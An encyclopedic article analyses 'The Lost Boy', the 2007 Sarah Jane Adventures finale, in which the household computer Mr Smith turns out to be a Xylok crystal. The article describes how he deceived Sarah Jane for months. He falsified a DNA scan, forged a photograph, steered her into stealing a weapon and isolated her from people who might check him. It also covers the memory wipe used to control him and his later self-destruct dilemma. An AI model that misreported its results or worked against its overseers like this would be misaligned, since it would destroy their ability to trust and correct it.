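# "The Lost Boy" (The Sarah Jane Adventures, 2007) and its treacherous household computer, Mr Smith

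## Who is Mr Smith, and why does Sarah Jane trust him?

"The Lost Boy" is the two-part story that closed the first series of *The Sarah Jane Adventures*, a BBC children's spin-off of *Doctor Who*, in November 2007. The journalist Sarah Jane Smith works from the attic of her house in Ealing, west London, to defend the Earth with a few teenagers and a talking computer she calls Mr Smith, voiced by Alexander Armstrong. In this story, Mr Smith turns out to be a Xylok, one of a crystalline alien species whose ship crashed into the Earth millions of years ago, and to have worked against her from the start. Sarah Jane never suspected it, and most young viewers probably had not either, since they had known him as part of the household for most of a year.

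### The series and its people

Russell T Davies, who had brought *Doctor Who* back to television in 2005, created the series for BBC Wales, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Sarah Jane Adventures, The*. It ran from 2007 to 2011 and ended because of the death of Elisabeth Sladen, who played Sarah Jane. It aired on BBC One and on CBBC, the BBC's children's channel, which targets children aged six to twelve, according to Byard's *A Hero Mumsy*.

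The writers had to work within limits because of that audience. In SFX's *Five Children and Smith* (2023), a magazine retrospective, Davies recalls a ban on blood and swearing. He also thought the Cybermen, *Doctor Who* villains who put human brains into metal bodies, were too horrible for five in the afternoon. But he still wanted big villains and the end of the world, and his rules allowed Mr Smith to be a traitor in the attic.

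Sarah Jane once travelled through space and time with the Doctor, the alien hero of the parent series, and has carried on his work at home since meeting him again. An alien species called the Bane grew Luke in a factory, using scans of about ten thousand visitors, and Sarah Jane adopts him after he escapes. Maria Jackson moves in across the road and is the first neighbour to learn what Sarah Jane does. Clyde Langer, the joker of the group, starts at the same school on the same day as Luke and Maria and forces his way into the secret. Maria's father, Alan, is newly divorced and good with computers, and he has barely taken in that aliens exist when the finale begins.

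### The finale on television and in print

Phil Ford wrote "The Lost Boy", Charles Martin directed it and Matthew Bouch produced it, according to the credits in Doctor Who Guide's *The Lost Boy*. Ford was the series' head writer. Davies, the executive producer, wrote notes on every draft but left most of the rewriting to Ford, though he seldom left it to the writers on *Doctor Who*.

The usual broadcast dates, 12 and 19 November 2007, are for the first showings on CBBC, which by then was running a week ahead of BBC One, as ratings reports on the site Doctor Who News show. For 12 November, Marcus (2007), in *Sarah Jane Ratings and AI*, put the CBBC audience for part one at 290,000, or 13.6% of the children watching television at the time. A week later Marcus (2007), in *Lost Boy*, reported 1.3 million viewers for part one on BBC One, the best figure since the series' premiere. It scored 84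 on the Appreciation Index (AI), which measures how much viewers enjoyed a programme. On CBBC, 350,000 people watched the conclusion. Most of the audience therefore saw the cliffhanger, in which Mr Smith reveals himself, on 19 November, and anyone with digital television could change channel and see how it ended that same evening.

These are overnight estimates. A table in The Sarah Jane Adventures Wiki's *Series Three* has higher numbers, 1.77 and 1.86 million for the two parts, probably because it includes people who watched recordings. Those are the table's two highest figures for the first series, though well below the 2.9 million for the opening special.

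References also disagree about who wrote the novelisation. Author Wars' *The Lost Boy*, which lists the book by its ISBN, credits Gary Russell, as do Doctor Who Guide and TARDIS Guide's *The Lost Boy*, while some others name Ford. Russell is the better answer, though the confusion is understandable because Ford wrote the script and novelised other stories of his own. BBC Children's Books published the book in November 2008. Its blurb promised a shocking truth about a loyal "friend", with inverted commas that hint at the betrayal.

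### The gap K-9 left

Mr Smith exists because the makers of *The Sarah Jane Adventures* had to write out K-9, the robot dog the Doctor gave Sarah Jane. The BBC's children's department had first asked Davies for a series about the Doctor's boyhood, but he refused and pitched one about Sarah Jane and K-9 instead. K-9 had been popular with *Doctor Who* viewers since the 1970s. The makers had to write him out because Bob Baker, one of the two writers who invented him, was developing a K-9 cartoon for the children's channel Jetix. The cartoon never appeared, though an Australian live-action series eventually did.

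Davies told SFX that he would happily have had K-9 rushing around the attic in every episode, and that the production asked each year for a few more appearances. Meanwhile, Sarah Jane needed someone to identify aliens and explain the science, and Mr Smith filled that role.

Byard cites a production history that traces Mr Smith to TIM, the computer in the 1970s children's adventure series *The Tomorrow People*. Gareth Roberts, who wrote the opening special with Davies, was devoted to that series. TIM was a dependable helper to its young heroes, so parents who recognised the type had reason to expect the same of Mr Smith. A computer may also have suited the budget. *The Sarah Jane Adventures* was chronically short of money, and the production could afford the attic as a standing set only because BBC Drama contributed a lump sum. A character built into the wall of that set could appear every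 week.

In the story, K-9 has spent a year and a half in space sealing off a black hole that a scientific project in Switzerland created. Sarah Jane can see him now and then through a wall safe in the attic, when he passes nearby.

### How viewers first met him

Mr Smith begins as a voice from upstairs in the opening special, "Invasion of the Bane", which aired on New Year's Day 2007. In TARDIS Guide's transcript, Sarah Jane has just brought the escaped boy home and is giving him tea and sandwiches when the voice calls her name. She tells the boy that there was no voice, then forbids him to go upstairs. He says she doesn't trust him, and she answers that she doesn't even know him.

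Sarah Jane is careful, at least with strangers. Before she lets Luke any further into her life, she scans him with her alien-detecting wristwatch, which shows a healthy human who came into existence 360 minutes earlier. She also notices that he has no navel and concludes that somebody grew him. Mrs Wormwood, who runs the Bane's factory, later confirms this to her face. This matters for the finale because Sarah Jane already had good evidence of where Luke came from, and none of it had come through Mr Smith.

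The children see the attic only because one of the Bane chases them there. Sarah Jane opens the safe and introduces K-9 as her friend. She asks him how he feels (he replies that he does not feel) and calls him a good dog. After he has gone, she says that she misses him and is now on her own. She says this with Mr Smith a few feet away behind the chimney breast, so she evidently doesn't count him as company.

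Mr Smith appears when Maria's new friend Kelsey taunts Sarah Jane for sitting among her gadgets and doing nothing. Sarah Jane calls his name and says "I need you". To a fanfare, the stone fireplace cracks open and a bank of consoles slides out with a large screen on top. Sarah Jane introduces him only as a computer. Maria adds that he must be an alien one, but nobody asks where he came from, who made him or what he might want. K-9's origins were never in doubt, because the Doctor had given him to Sarah Jane.

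When Sarah Jane wants to speak to Mrs Wormwood directly, Mr Smith finds the link within moments and reads out a string of some thirty digits. Maria is amazed that they can simply ring up the enemy, and Sarah Jane explains that he can hack into anything. The call achieves nothing, but Luke has memorised the number, and at the climax he keys it into an alien communicator and brings the factory down on the Bane. Mr Smith's first act on screen therefore helps to save the world, although the credit belongs to Luke's memory.

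His second, quieter favour is to arrange Luke's adoption. Maria wonders how Sarah Jane can adopt a boy with no birth certificate and no parents she could name. Sarah Jane replies that Mr Smith has sorted it, "officially done and dusted". Nobody explains how, but he has presumably created or altered government records. The adoption passes as a happy ending, and it is one for Luke, but it also means that Sarah Jane's legal claim to her son rests on paperwork her computer arranged.

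### What he could reach

His duties grew over the following stories. Tardis' *Mr Smith*, an entry in a fan encyclopaedia, describes his early work as mostly hacking other computers and showing information on alien species from a large but incomplete database. In "Warriors of Kudlak", he secretly monitors alien ships and their communications. In "Revenge of the Slitheen", about a family of alien criminals who wear the skins of people they have killed, he exposes the family's plan by mapping every building its front company has put up around the world.

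He could also shape what the public believed. After the Slitheen blacked out cities across the globe, Sarah Jane had him plant a cover story, according to Millennium Effect's fan guide *The Sarah Jane Adventures 1.5*. She needed him to falsify the news because her work depends on secrecy.

Mr Smith shows his greatest power in "Whatever Happened to Sarah Jane?", the story immediately before the finale, when he uses magnetic repulsion to turn aside a meteorite heading for Earth. In the same story, Maria finds herself in an altered history where Sarah Jane died in 1964. She calls for Mr Smith and gets no answer, because there is no computer in the chimney. Viewers had therefore seen Maria need his help and be unable to get it a week before he betrayed everyone.

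By that point Mr Smith had access to communications, official records and the news, and could move objects in space, from inside the family home. Sarah Jane gave the orders, but nobody could check how he carried them out. She had chosen to work apart from the government and the secret organisations that deal with aliens because she thought they were too quick to use force. K-9, the only other machine that might have noticed something wrong, was stuck beside a black hole. She still had her watch and her good sense, which had served her well with Luke, but she had no particular reason to use either to check a computer that kept being useful.

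Mr Smith failed once, during the Slitheen's attack, when the power drain shut him down before he could identify their weakness. Clyde had to work it out from a teacher's horror at a chip sandwich with vinegar on it. No one thought worse of Mr Smith for this, because the power cut was to blame.

### Early hints

Fans have looked back for early signs of Mr Smith's treachery. The Tardis entry states that he briefly showed Clyde his "dark side" in "Revenge of the Slitheen", but it quotes no dialogue. Its suggestion that he had already seen a use for the Slitheen is the encyclopaedia's own conjecture. According to the synopsis in Doctor Who Guide's *Revenge of the Slitheen*, Clyde, new to the attic, tries near the end to question Mr Smith about what he is doing in Sarah Jane's home, but the others are busy covering up the week's events. Neither that synopsis nor the long plot summary in Tardis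 Wiki's *Revenge of the Slitheen (TV story)* mentions a threat. Clyde does seem to have questioned Mr Smith, but the menace in the reply is less certain and may have been a matter of Armstrong's delivery.

Another candidate, earlier and odder, is a rumour Kelsey repeats at the bus stop in "Invasion of the Bane", before anyone has set foot in the attic. She says somebody once saw Sarah Jane talking to a big crystal, and that the crystal moved. In January 2007 this was just neighbourhood gossip about a mad woman, but after the finale it sounds very much like a description of a Xylok.

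It is hard to say whether the writers meant it that way. Roberts worked on both scripts and Ford wrote the finale, so a deliberate clue would imply that they had agreed on the betrayal early. In his SFX interview, Davies explains how the series ended up without K-9, but not when anyone decided that Mr Smith, K-9's replacement, would betray Sarah Jane.

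## How does Mr Smith deceive Sarah Jane, and how is he found out?

Sarah Jane first explains where Mr Smith came from in part two of the finale, when Alan asks her just after Mr Smith has shot at her. According to Tardis Wiki's *The Lost Boy (TV story)*, eighteen months earlier a geologist had sent her a crystal from the site of the Krakatoa eruption. She worked out that it was a memory cell from a crashed spaceship. It contacted her through her laptop, offered to help her track aliens on Earth and designed a computer to house itself, which she built. K-9 had been away for at least that long, so he probably never examined the crystal.

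Sarah Jane had therefore always known that there was an alien crystal behind her chimney breast, but Mr Smith hid from her that there were others. According to Millennium Effect, the crash happened 60 million years ago, and the rest of the Xylok have been stuck inside the Earth ever since. Mr Smith is still in touch with them, and since the day she built him he has been planning to free them by breaking the planet open. He doesn't want to rule it. Behr, in *Retro Rewind*, a review of the story, calls his motive completely understandable, except that it means killing the human race. Killing them doesn't trouble Mr Smith, and TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, describes "a certain relish" in how he goes about it.

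### The pact with the Slitheen

Mr Smith needs a weapon to break a planet, but he cannot leave the attic to get one. He chooses a headset at the Pharos Institute, a research centre, that uses a technology called MITRE to amplify the power to move objects by thought. When Sarah Jane sees the headset tested, it moves a basketball, which bursts. Luke's mind has far more of this power than an ordinary human's, so the headset could move the Moon if he wore it.

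Mr Smith recruited his builders from the Slitheen who survived their defeat by Sarah Jane at the children's school in "Revenge of the Slitheen". He offered them revenge and a way to restore their fortunes. One was a child whose father had died in that defeat, killed by his own machinery. According to TV Tropes, Sarah Jane had tried to save them both, but the boy didn't know that. He went to work at Pharos in the skin of Nathan Goss, a twelve-year-old prodigy whom the press called the "Young Einstein".

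It isn't quite clear who designed the headset. Sarah Jane guesses that the Slitheen picked up the plans somewhere in the galaxy, but in Doctor Who Guide's synopsis the Slitheen tell her that Mr Smith helped them develop it. The Slitheen meant to use Luke's mind to perfect the technology and then sell it. The process would kill Luke, which suited Nathan.

Two adult Slitheen took the skins of a slim couple, Jay and Heidi Stafford. Disguised Slitheen had always been fat, because they had to squeeze large bodies into human skins, but this family had improved the compression technology. The Staffords therefore didn't look like the disguised Slitheen Sarah Jane knew.

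### The case for Ashley Stafford

The trap begins with a television news report in which the Staffords appeal for their son Ashley, who has been missing for five months. He was last known to be boarding the bus to the Bane's factory, and he looks exactly like Luke in his picture.

Most of this story fits what Sarah Jane already knows. Luke did come out of that factory, at about that time, with no memory of any earlier life. Mr Smith had to lie only about whether the Bane had made the boy or stolen him.

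Mr Smith says he must scan Luke to be sure. Luke protests that the Bane created him, but Sarah Jane insists on the scan, and Mr Smith reports that Luke and Ashley are a genetic match. She says it must be a mistake, because Luke has no navel. Mr Smith gives the odd explanation that the Bane removed it, and she has no Bane to ask whether this is true. In Doctor Who Guide's version, the Bane saw no purpose in it, while in Tardis Wiki's, they hatch from eggs and find navels offensive.

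Sarah Jane asks Mr Smith whether the scan could be wrong. He puts the odds against it at around four billion to one and tells her, "I don't make mistakes". Millennium Effect remarks that he is carefully ignoring the fact that he does lie. Both answers could be true, but Sarah Jane is asking about accidents, and a scanner that never goes wrong doesn't stop someone from misreporting what it found. The odds he gives are only as reliable as the scan result, since both come from him.

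Sarah Jane had other evidence that the Bane had made Luke, from her watch's reading and from Mrs Wormwood herself. She had also heard it from the Trickster, the villain of the previous story, who rewrites history to cause chaos. In Doctor Who Guide's account of *Whatever Happened to Sarah Jane?*, he tells her that Luke was never born in his altered world because the Bane never reached Earth. A contributor to the Discontinuity Index, a fan forum for plot holes, argues that this should have settled the matter, since a kidnapped human boy would still have existed without the Bane. This is a good point, and nobody on the forum answers it, but Sarah Jane might reasonably have distrusted anything the Trickster told her.

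Behr is more forgiving, and thinks that neither Sarah Jane nor the audience had any reason to suspect deceit. I would say that the audience soon knows the parents are false, because it sees the Staffords reporting to something called the Xylok through a glowing green television, but it doesn't know who the Xylok is. Behr recalls being confused about how Mr Smith could have blundered so badly. Sarah Jane is in a similar position, except that she hasn't seen the Staffords' reports. She has grounds to doubt Mr Smith's result but doesn't yet doubt him, so she takes her doubts to him.

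Mr Smith also faked a photograph of Luke with the Staffords at Ashley's birthday party. They keep it at their house in Hammersmith to show anyone who asks.

### A case to take her mind off things

Mr Smith doesn't need to report Sarah Jane to the police, because Luke's face is on the news and somebody is bound to recognise him. Maria's mother, Chrissie, who says she always had her suspicions, makes the call. Sarah Jane acts in good faith on the false test result. She tells Luke that he must go to the people he belongs with and leads him outside to the Staffords herself, and the police take her away.

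UNIT, the military organisation that deals with aliens and that Sarah Jane once worked with, soon gets her released. She comes home convinced that she was wrong to involve children in her work. She tells Maria to forget her and says Clyde and Alan should too. Tardis treats this separation as one of Mr Smith's aims. It helps him, because Sarah Jane has now sent away everyone who might question what she does next.

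Mr Smith then emerges from the chimney without being called, though until now Sarah Jane has had to say that she needs him. He tells her that everything in the universe needs a purpose, and mentions that the Pharos Institute has been experimenting with alien technology. On a first viewing this seems tactful, because he is offering her work after she has lost her son and her closest friend in a day.

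At Pharos, Professor Rivers shows Sarah Jane the headset and introduces her to Nathan, who is so rude that she insults him on her way out. Back in the attic, she says that something about him made her blood run cold. She is right to be suspicious, and Mr Smith encourages her. He tells her that MITRE is beyond even Nathan's intelligence and that the headsets could destroy planets in the wrong hands. He says he will need one of them to learn more.

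Nearly all of this is true. Nathan is not what he seems, and the technology is alien and can destroy planets. Mr Smith leaves out only that the wrong hands are his own. Sarah Jane goes back at night, disarms the alarms with her sonic lipstick, shakes off a guard on a motorbike and brings the headset home. The adult Slitheen tell Nathan not to worry about her, because the Xylok, Mr Smith, has warned them that she might interfere.

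### What he could not control

The plan starts to fail on the Staffords' doorstep. Clyde has skipped school to see Luke, and Heidi turns him away, but she also claims that Ashley was a stunning skateboarder. Clyde has seen Luke on a skateboard and knows that he has poor balance. A wiped memory might explain why Luke doesn't care about football, as Jay says Ashley did, but it is harder to see how it would affect his balance. Clyde also notices that Heidi looks nothing like her supposed son.

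Jay also slips up when he forbids Luke, who is locked in his bedroom, to see Maria and Clyde. Luke notices because he has never mentioned their names. He can't tell anyone, though, and Clyde leaves without seeing him banging on the window.

Clyde suspects that the birthday photograph is a fake and takes it to show Sarah Jane. She is driving off to steal the headset as he arrives, so he lets himself in with the spare key and asks Mr Smith to analyse the photograph. "You're right, Clyde," Mr Smith replies. "It is fake. I faked it." He announces that he is a Xylok, that he has a purpose and that Clyde is part of it. Two beams of light then turn Clyde into data and store him inside the computer, and part one ends with Mr Smith laughing alone in the attic.

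Clyde reasoned well when he spotted a false claim, doubted the photograph that supported it and went to have it examined. But the household's only expert on faked photographs was Mr Smith, who had forged this one.

When Clyde stops answering his phone, Maria and Alan go to look for him. They climb through an open window at the Staffords' house and find a skin suit hanging on a door. Maria, who has met the Slitheen before, recognises it at once. It is the first physical evidence in the story that has not come through Mr Smith. TV Tropes fairly complains that the suit is left there only so that Maria can find it.

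The suit proves that the parents are impostors, so the DNA match was wrong. Sarah Jane does not yet conclude that Mr Smith deceived her. According to Tardis Wiki, she and Maria go upstairs to talk to him after Maria tells her about the Slitheen.

A message from Clyde saves them. Inside the computer, he has had to listen as Sarah Jane handed over the headset. He manages to reach Alan's computer across the road, which Chrissie has already noticed is malfunctioning, and warns that Mr Smith is evil. Alan runs over to the attic. Mr Smith produces a gun, says that they and the Slitheen have been useful but that he no longer needs them, and opens fire. They escape to the Jacksons' house, where they wonder at first whether a virus or some other fault has turned Mr Smith against them. Sarah Jane goes back over the story of the crystal only when Alan asks about Mr Smith's origins.

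Mr Smith calls Clyde's trick "refreshingly unpredictable" before knocking him out. The trick was possible because Mr Smith wanted a live hostage and had stored Clyde inside his own machinery, which gave Clyde a way to use it.

### Luke goes home

Being found out does Mr Smith little immediate harm, because he has the headset and needs only Luke. Sarah Jane works out that the Slitheen must be behind the experiments at Pharos and rushes there with Maria and Alan. On the way, they stop at a chip shop for vinegar, which Slitheen can't stand. This leaves Mr Smith alone in the attic with his prisoner.

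At Pharos, the Slitheen strap Luke into a chair and switch on a headset. His mind is too strong for the equipment, and the computer overloads. He uses the power to break free and runs, narrowly missing his rescuers. Mr Smith had expected him to escape and head for the place where he felt safe.

Nathan forces the rescuers to put down their vinegar by threatening Maria, and the two sides then compare what they know. The Slitheen say that Mr Smith came to them with a promise of revenge, and Sarah Jane says that he sent her to steal a headset from them. Neither side had known about the other's part, and the Slitheen now realise that he used them to build the device and her to deliver it. Nathan had distrusted him all along, and Alien Species Wiki quotes his warning, "Never trust a Xylok", which the adults ignored. Sarah Jane stole the headset because she had been warned what such headsets could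 do to a planet, and remembering that warning helps her see what this one is for.

In the attic, Mr Smith stops lying and locks the door. He tells Luke that he is holding Clyde and will kill him unless Luke puts on the headset. Luke gives in, and the computer uses his mind to pull the Moon towards the Earth. Storms, fires and floods break out across the world. Sarah Jane realises that the Earth will break apart long before the Moon reaches it, which is all the buried Xylok need.

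According to TV Tropes, the flaw in Mr Smith's plan is that he fails to foresee that the two parties he has cheated might join forces. Nathan would happily leave and let his enemies die, but Sarah Jane points out that the Slitheen ship could not get clear in time. To save themselves, the adult Slitheen let her use their teleport to return to the attic, and Alan gives her a computer virus to take with her.

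### Does the plan make sense?

The plot hole reviewers notice most is the five-month gap between Ashley's supposed disappearance and his parents' television appeal. Millennium Effect asks whether parents would wait that long, and why none of the people who recognise Luke wonder why the picture has only just surfaced. Behr finds it strange that nobody in the story remarks on the delay. Neither offers an explanation. The plot accounts for the schemers' timing, but not for why Sarah Jane, a journalist, fails to ask about it. The lie had to date Ashley's disappearance to the events at the Bane's factory, and Mr Smith made his pact with the Slitheen only after their later defeat at the school.

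Millennium Effect also questions why Sarah Jane gave her computer a gun. In the origin story, Mr Smith designed the machine, so she may not have understood everything she was building.

A larger difficulty is that Luke already lived in the house, so once the headset was in the attic, Mr Smith could have waited for him to come home from school. Instead he handed the boy to people who meant to kill him and relied on him to survive and return. The best defence of this plan is that the Slitheen would not have built the headset without the promise of Luke, and that Sarah Jane was easier to send out stealing once she had lost him. But it was still an enormous risk, because only Luke's mind could do the job.

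In the previous story, Mr Smith turned aside a meteorite that was approaching through a blind spot in the authorities' radar, though he could have done nothing and let it hit. The only explanation available comes from The Discontinuity Index, which argues that a meteorite would devastate life on Earth but come nowhere near breaking the planet open, so he needed something much bigger. This is a fan's reasoning, not something the episode establishes, but it makes sense. Even the colossal eruption of Krakatoa freed only one crystal. An impact that killed Luke and the Slitheen would also have deprived Mr Smith of the means to free the rest, so as long as he needed them alive, he had his own reasons to save the world when Sarah Jane asked him to.

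## How is Mr Smith stopped, and what becomes of him?

By the time the adult Slitheen agree to lend Sarah Jane their teleport, Luke is wearing the headset and the Moon is heading for Earth. According to Tardis Wiki, Alan had already grabbed Nathan's teleport control as the boy was about to leave, which may have helped her persuade them.

Sarah Jane asks Alan whether he can destroy Mr Smith with a computer virus. While he is working on it, Chrissie phones from the middle of a storm to say that she needs to be with him and Maria, and the line goes dead. Alan then says he can get a virus capable of wiping out the world's banking network, which a cyber terrorist once tried to do with it. He tells her that she isn't the only one with unorthodox contacts, and copies the virus onto a disk. He can't guarantee that it will work, because Mr Smith is more than a computer.

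### The fight in the attic

Sarah Jane teleports home and finds Luke still trapped in the headset. Mr Smith tells her what he is doing and why, and points out that she has helped him. He releases Clyde out of mercy, though Clyde would still die with the rest of the planet, and then aims his gun at Sarah Jane.

In part one, Mr Smith came out of the chimney uncalled and comforted Sarah Jane by saying that everything needs a purpose. Now he returns to the idea. "Yours is to die so that the Xylok will live," he says in the dialogue that Millennium Effect quotes, and he asks what life she has anyway, alone in her attic. The insult is well chosen, because in "Invasion of the Bane" Mrs Wormwood had taunted her about her lonely life, and Mr Smith had been within earshot when Sarah Jane said that she was on her own.

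As Mr Smith talks, Sarah Jane backs up against the wall safe and enters the combination. She tells him to meet her dog and orders K-9 to protect her. K-9 replies, "Affirmative Mistress," and rolls into the attic firing.

K-9 and Mr Smith shoot at each other, which gives Sarah Jane time to get the virus into the computer. (Tardis says Alan uses the virus, but both detailed plot summaries say Sarah Jane does.) Mr Smith begins to lose his memory. Sarah Jane tells him that without memories he has no purpose, and that without a purpose he cannot destroy the planet. According to Tardis, he then asks for instructions.

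The Earth is still in danger because the Moon keeps approaching. Sarah Jane orders Mr Smith to release Luke and gives him a new purpose, to save the Earth. He accepts and sends the Moon back into orbit. In Doctor Who Guide's account, she has him release Luke first, so it isn't clear how he moves the Moon without Luke's mind, which had been pulling it.

K-9 goes back to his black hole and the Slitheen go home to their planet, though everyone expects them to return. Sarah Jane, who had sent everyone away in part one, stands in the garden with Luke, Maria, Clyde, Alan and Chrissie and says that she never expected to find a family. She explains that Mr Smith will soon reboot with the purpose of protecting the Earth, and everyone seems content to trust him again because of this.

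### The dog and the computer

K-9 is frank about being a machine. In TARDIS Guide's transcript of the opening special, when Sarah Jane asks how he feels, he calls the question a "misunderstanding of the functional nature of this unit" and reports that his circuits are working at full capacity. When she calls him a good dog, he says "Affection noted, mistress". He expresses regret that he must leave, but it sounds like a formality.

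Mr Smith seems slightly the warmer of the two because he calls Sarah Jane by her name and comes to find her when she is at her lowest. But his other lines in the special are mostly of the "Accessing" kind, and Tardis describes his early manner as cold and clinical. Even when he visited her after she lost Luke, he was trying to get the headset.

A clearer difference between them is that Mr Smith has aims of his own. K-9 shows no sign of wanting anything beyond the jobs his owners give him, so he has nothing to hide from Sarah Jane. In the attic, he obeys her without asking what is going on or why he should shoot at Mr Smith. Mr Smith wants to rescue his people, and every favour he did for Sarah Jane also kept him in a position to do so.

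K-9's prompt obedience is hard to reconcile with the special, in which he told Maria that he could not come out until he had sealed the breach, and Sarah Jane said that the black hole would swallow the Earth if it got free. In the finale he comes out as soon as she opens the safe. Perhaps leaving the black hole for a few minutes did no harm, or perhaps he judged that the Earth faced a more urgent threat.

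### Was it right to wipe his memory?

Behr places the story in "a morally grey zone", partly because Sarah Jane defeats Mr Smith by wiping his memory and then sets about "convincing him to willingly be your slave". He raises this serious objection in passing, as part of a joke about what the BBC considered suitable for children.

Behr weakens it himself by describing Mr Smith as basically a computer program doing what he was created to do, since few people would worry about reinstalling a program. In the story, though, Mr Smith is a living crystal, and nobody created him to free the Xylok, who are his own kind. If he is a person, Sarah Jane has destroyed most of what made him that person and put what was left to work.

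The obvious reply is that he was about to kill everyone on Earth, starting with the people in the room. Sarah Jane usually gives her enemies a chance to back down. She had telephoned Mrs Wormwood to ask the Bane to leave because, as she told Maria, she wanted to be fair. This time she had a gun pointed at her and the Moon was out of its orbit. K-9 might have been able to destroy Mr Smith, but then Mr Smith could not have put the Moon back. She needed him working and on her side, and her only way to achieve that was an untested virus.

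This is a good defence of what Sarah Jane did in the attic, but it doesn't cover what came afterwards. Once the Moon was back in place, she had time to tell Mr Smith who he had been and ask what he wanted. She could also have looked for a way to free the other Xylok without destroying the planet. The finale shows her doing neither, and the Xylok remain stuck after 60 million years. Mr Smith's willingness to serve her hardly excuses this, since she has removed his reasons for refusing. But telling him the truth might have revived the plan and would have put everyone else's lives at risk, so Behr's "grey zone" seems about right.

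### What the ending leaves unexplained

Millennium Effect asks why the buried Xylok never contact Mr Smith again, given that he had been in touch with them all along, and why the virus stops once it has deleted his first purpose. The finale explains neither. A reboot might have cleared out the virus, but he has to receive his new purpose and move the Moon before he reboots, while the virus is presumably still active.

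The Xylok's silence is more puzzling because Mr Smith still knows that he is one of them. He says so in the 2009 story "Prisoner of the Judoon", according to Tardis Wiki's *Prisoner of the Judoon (TV story)*. In the same story, his screen flickers through some of his old analyses, including one that shows a Slitheen from the first series, so he must have kept or recovered some records from before the wipe. Yet his long biography on Tardis Wiki mentions no further contact with his people and no attempt to find them.

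### The reformed Mr Smith

His first big test came in the 2008 *Doctor Who* two-parter "The Stolen Earth" and "Journey's End", when the Daleks moved the Earth across space. Sarah Jane went to find the Doctor and left Luke with Mr Smith, who promised to protect him. Less than a year earlier, Mr Smith had used the boy's mind to pull the Moon towards the Earth. He also linked the world's telephone networks to call the Doctor, and later used codes from K-9 to help tow the Earth home.

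"The Last Sontaran", which opened the second series that September, gave Mr Smith a more fluid screen pattern and a friendlier manner. TheLogBook's episode guide, *The Sarah Jane Adventures*, suggests that the reboot may account for the new look. Sarah Jane asks whether he has also acquired a sense of humour, and he promises to run a diagnostics check immediately. When Maria moves to America, he says a fond goodbye. As she looks round the attic for the last time, she sees the headset he had used to nearly end the world, kept among Sarah Jane's souvenirs a few feet from him.

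K-9 came home for longer spells from 2009, and the two machines, which had once shot at each other, now bickered over which was more useful. Mr Smith called K-9 "the dog". When K-9 left for university with Luke in 2010, Mr Smith told him that he could get in touch if he needed to, which K-9 took to mean that he would be missed.

"Prisoner of the Judoon", also by Phil Ford, tests Mr Smith's new purpose. Androvax, an escaped alien prisoner who can take over other people's bodies, takes over Sarah Jane's. He uses it to consult Mr Smith about a crashed spaceship, then orders him to self-destruct in sixty seconds, which would destroy the whole of Bannerman Road. Mr Smith tells the children to run but keeps counting. Captain Tybo, one of the rhino-like Judoon police, wants to shoot him. According to Doctor Who Guide, Luke instead argues that Mr Smith must override the order because it contradicts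 his central protocol, which is to defend the Earth. Mr Smith stops with one second left.

In Tardis' account, Luke also reminds Mr Smith that purpose is the most important thing to a Xylok. Luke thus saves everybody by appealing to the same trait that made Mr Smith ready to kill him in 2007. His success complicates Behr's picture of Mr Smith as a slave, because it shows that Mr Smith can refuse an order that seems to come from Sarah Jane if somebody gives him a good enough reason. But it is worrying that he needed Luke to give him one. He had warned people to leave, so he knew that people would die, and he evidently hadn't seen this as a conflict with his purpose. Luke's argument is also a little generous, because blowing up a street is far less serious than destroying the Earth.

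In "Goodbye, Sarah Jane Smith" (2010), Mr Smith remains loyal, but Sarah Jane loses control of him. Ruby White, a newcomer who is secretly an alien that feeds on other people's excitement, drains Sarah Jane until she believes she is too old for the work. Sarah Jane hands over the house and the computer to Ruby, and orders Mr Smith to stop obeying her voice. When she realises something is wrong, she can no longer command him. Mr Smith warns Clyde that Ruby is dangerous, but Ruby shuts him down with the help of her own computer, Mr White.

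Ruby's side also fakes a farewell message from Sarah Jane and delivers it through Mr Smith. Clyde and Rani Chandra, who joined the group after Maria left, aren't convinced by it, according to theLogBook's *Goodbye, Sarah Jane Smith*, and Luke comes back from university because he can't reach his mother. Clyde had once brought Mr Smith a photograph that Mr Smith himself had faked, but this time Mr Smith is on his side and needs rescuing. K-9 resets Mr White, which restores Mr Smith. Mr Smith later puts Sarah Jane's voice back on the list and finally admits that K-9 isn't so bad.

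Davies gave Mr Smith a farewell in "Farewell, Sarah Jane", a short webcast from April 2020 about Sarah Jane's funeral, with Jacob Dudman voicing him in place of Armstrong. Mr Smith tells Luke, Clyde and Rani that Sarah Jane wanted him and the house shut down to wait for their next owner. Rani stays behind and says she doesn't believe Sarah Jane is dead and the Doctor must have come back for her. Mr Smith agrees, though he may be lying to comfort her.

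In a 2022 episode of the BBC Sounds audio drama *Redacted*, according to Tardis, listeners learn that Mr Smith gave Rani some of his technology for projecting holograms before he went back into the chimney for good.

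## Is Mr Smith a picture of artificial intelligence, and was he taken as one?

Mr Smith's mind is a crystal that had spent millions of years underground before Sarah Jane built a computer to house it. He nevertheless looks like an artificial intelligence. He occupies a bank of consoles with a screen on top, he responds to a spoken command, and a computer virus defeats him.

### What kind of thing is he?

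Accounts of the story describe the crystal in two ways. In Sarah Jane's account it is a "memory cell", which sounds like a spare part from the ship. But in Doctor Who Guide's synopsis Mr Smith talks about the rest of his race, and Millennium Effect calls the crystal a piece of a crystalline lifeform. Both descriptions could be right if the ship used living crystals as its memory. Or Sarah Jane may have been mistaken, because she formed her opinion before she had heard of the Xylok, and Mr Smith had good reason not to correct her.

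TV Tropes lists Mr Smith under "A.I. Is a Crapshoot", its heading for artificial minds that turn out badly, but adds that, strictly speaking, he is working exactly as his original designers intended. Elsewhere, the page describes him as carrying out a "master directive" from his creators, and the Xylok as a race of supercomputers. On this reading he is an AI, but a very old one that hasn't malfunctioned.

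The trouble is that neither Doctor Who Guide's scene-by-scene synopsis nor the long biography on Tardis mentions any designers. The idea that Mr Smith had them may come from his favourite word, "purpose", which we usually use when somebody has made a thing to do a job. But he applies the word to everything in the universe, including Sarah Jane.

Tardis argues that he is a living being, citing his sadistic laugh. This is weak evidence, because fictional computers often laugh. Stronger evidence is that he has kin and is ready to destroy a planet for them. Nathan also treats the Xylok as a people with a bad reputation when he warns about them, and in the version quoted by Alien Species Wiki he adds that they are on nobody's side but their own.

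Later stories treat Mr Smith as an alien or a machine, whichever suits the plot. According to Tardis, when robots remove the human race from the Earth in "The Empty Planet" (2010), they take him too and leave the computer an empty shell, so he and the machine are evidently separable. In "The Curse of Clyde Langer" (2011), a curse that turns people against Clyde doesn't affect him because he isn't human. Also in 2011, he is nervous of Sky, a girl who joins the household, because she tends to blow up electrical devices. Tardis Musings' *M is for... Mr Smith* (2024), a fan profile, calls the crystal at his core a ruthless alien.

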